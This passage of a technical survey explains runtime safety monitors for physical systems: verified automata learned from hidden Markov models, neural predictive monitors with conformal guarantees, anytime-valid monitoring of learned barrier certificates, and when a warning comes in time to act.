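Van der Maas and Junges also ran the learner without the exact check, using up to 100,000 random traces for each equivalence query. In 6 of 38 benchmarks, the resulting monitor missed alarms, and in each of the six, the worst missed trace had a risk of 1.00 to two decimal places. Such traces are rare, because if none of 100,000 random traces is misclassified, then with 95 per cent confidence misclassified traces have a total probability of at most 0.00003. But monitors are meant to catch rare dangers, and only the exact check found these. On some models, the version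 with the exact check also finished sooner.

All this assumes the HMM's probabilities are correct. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) relaxes this assumption by defining monitors for interval HMMs, in which each transition probability has only a lower and an upper bound. If the car might leave a dry segment with any probability between 0.05 and 0.3, the risk after a single icy reading could exceed 0.25. A monitor that must never miss an alarm would then have to warn one reading earlier.

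### Neural predictive monitoring

An HMM with a few hundred states poorly describes a helicopter or a chemical process, whose states vary continuously. Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2021), in *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability*, train neural networks to monitor such systems. The networks use a short sequence of noisy observations to predict whether the system will reach an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. The systems they consider evolve deterministically, so a simulation from the true state gives the correct label for each training example.

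They compare two designs. The end-to-end design uses one network to classify observations directly as "safe" or "unsafe". In the two-step design, one network reconstructs the recent states from the observations and a second classifies them. The second network is first trained on true states, so errors in the reconstructed states could cause it to misclassify them. A final round of training adjusts both networks together to address this.

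With conformal prediction, the monitor returns a set that can contain "safe", "unsafe", both or neither. Another classifier uses the same scores to flag predictions that are probably wrong. The table gives results for five of the six systems, each tested on 10,000 independent sequences. The last three columns cover the two-step design.

| System | State dimensions | Accuracy, end-to-end | Accuracy, two-step | Violations missed | Of these, flagged | All predictions flagged |
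|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 96.3% | 98.4% | 91 | 81 | 10.0% |
| Coupled oscillators | 4 | 99.2% | 99.7% | 17 | 17 | 3.5% |
| Water tanks | 3 | 98.9% | 98.9% | 56 | 52 | 10.5% |
| Enzyme model | 7 | 98.9% | 99.2% | 52 | 52 | 6.1% |
| Helicopter | 28 | 99.6% | 99.8% | 8 | 8 | 4.0% |

The helicopter monitor receives only a noisy altitude reading. Its task is still easier than one might expect with 28 dimensions, because "unsafe" means an altitude below zero within five steps. Training took 15 minutes for the end-to-end design and 40 for the two-step design. A prediction takes less than a microsecond, and computing its uncertainty takes up to two milliseconds.

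Cairoli and colleagues also retrained the networks on sequences that the classifier had flagged. For the pendulum's two-step monitor, the share of sets that contained the right answer rose from 94.9 to 97.3 per cent, against a target of 95. But they had also added some of the flagged sequences to the calibration data, which invalidated the conformal guarantee because the calibration data no longer matched the test data. Recalibrating on fresh sequences from the original distribution would restore the guarantee.

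### A proof and a coverage bound

| | Verified automaton | Neural monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Needs | An HMM with exact probabilities | A simulator and independent sample sequences |
| Guarantees | The right decision on every trace up to the horizon | A set that contains the right answer with probability at least 0.95 |
| Missed alarms | None above the threshold | No separate limit |
| Fails if | The probabilities are wrong or the run is too long | New sequences come from a different distribution |
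| Largest system tested | 470 states | 28 continuous dimensions |

The coverage bound is an average over safe and dangerous sequences. If only 2 per cent of sequences lead to a violation, a monitor that always answers "safe" is right 98 per cent of the time and misses every violation. The accuracy figures have the same weakness, since they don't show how many test sequences were dangerous. Calibrating on dangerous sequences alone, as Kim and colleagues did with spills in their robot experiments, would limit the share of violations the monitor misses.

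The bound also requires exchangeable sequences, but a deployed monitor reads overlapping segments of a single run, which are not exchangeable. Cairoli and colleagues found in experiments that coverage stayed close to the target on such data, but the bound does not guarantee this.

The proof for the automaton has no such gap between average and individual cases, but its assumptions are harder to meet. An engineer can estimate an HMM's probabilities from data, but the proof then applies only to the estimated model. The neural monitor depends on a model too, because its training and calibration labels come from a simulator.

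### Monitoring a learned certificate

A monitor can also test whether an earlier guarantee still holds. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, do this for a barrier function B, whose value must not rise on average. Their work assumes that the state is visible. The monitor starts with a score of 1 and at each step multiplies it by

1 + λ(B(x′) − B(x)),

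where x and x′ are the current and next states, and λ is a non-negative number chosen before the step and small enough that the factor cannot be negative. If the certificate is valid, the expected score never rises, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α = 0.05, the monitor raises an alarm at a score of 20, and at most 5 per cent of runs with a valid certificate cause a false alarm, however often someone checks the score.

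There is no matching limit on missed alarms, and gathering the evidence takes time. If λ is 5 and B rises by 0.05 at every step, the score passes 20 after 14 steps. If B started at 0.1, it has reached 0.8 by then, and the certificate's lower bound on the probability of staying safe has fallen from 0.9 to 0.2. An alarm is evidence against the certificate and does not necessarily mean the robot will fail. Cao and colleagues report that linking the alarm to a predefined intervention reduced unsafe runs of a learned robot policy.

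### Warning while there is still time

A correct warning prevents harm only if a safe response is still available. In the earlier braking example, a car 5 metres from a wall at a speed of 3 can't stop in time, so a warning at that point is correct but useless. The icy-road monitor has the same problem, because the car is probably already off the road when the warning comes.

A different risk function makes the monitor warn earlier. Suppose r(s) is the probability that the car will be off the road after the next step, which is 0.1 on a dry segment, 0.25 on ice and 1 off the road. After the readings "dry, icy", the car is on ice with probability 0.9 and off the road with probability 0.1, so the risk is 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.325. With the same threshold of 0.25, the monitor now warns after the first icy reading, when the car is probably still on the road. Van der Maas and Junges use similar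 risk functions in their benchmarks, such as the probability of reaching a bad state within a few steps. The neural monitors predict between 1 and 20 steps ahead, and one step may not leave enough time to respond.

Even this risk function assumes that the system carries on as before, so it doesn't show whether braking would help. A designer could instead choose the backup controller in advance and let r(s) be the probability that it fails if it takes over one step later. The monitor would then warn while a switch is still likely to succeed. Once the backup controller has taken over, the original HMM no longer describes the system, so the monitor's proof applies only up to the first warning.

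The backup controller can't see the hidden state either, so it can be certain of avoiding harm only if a single strategy, based on what it observes, works from every state the system might be in. The set of those possible states, called the belief support, is then "winning" for pure avoidance. A shield permits only actions that keep the belief support winning, whereas a monitor's warning can be correct but come too late for any response to be certain of avoiding harm.
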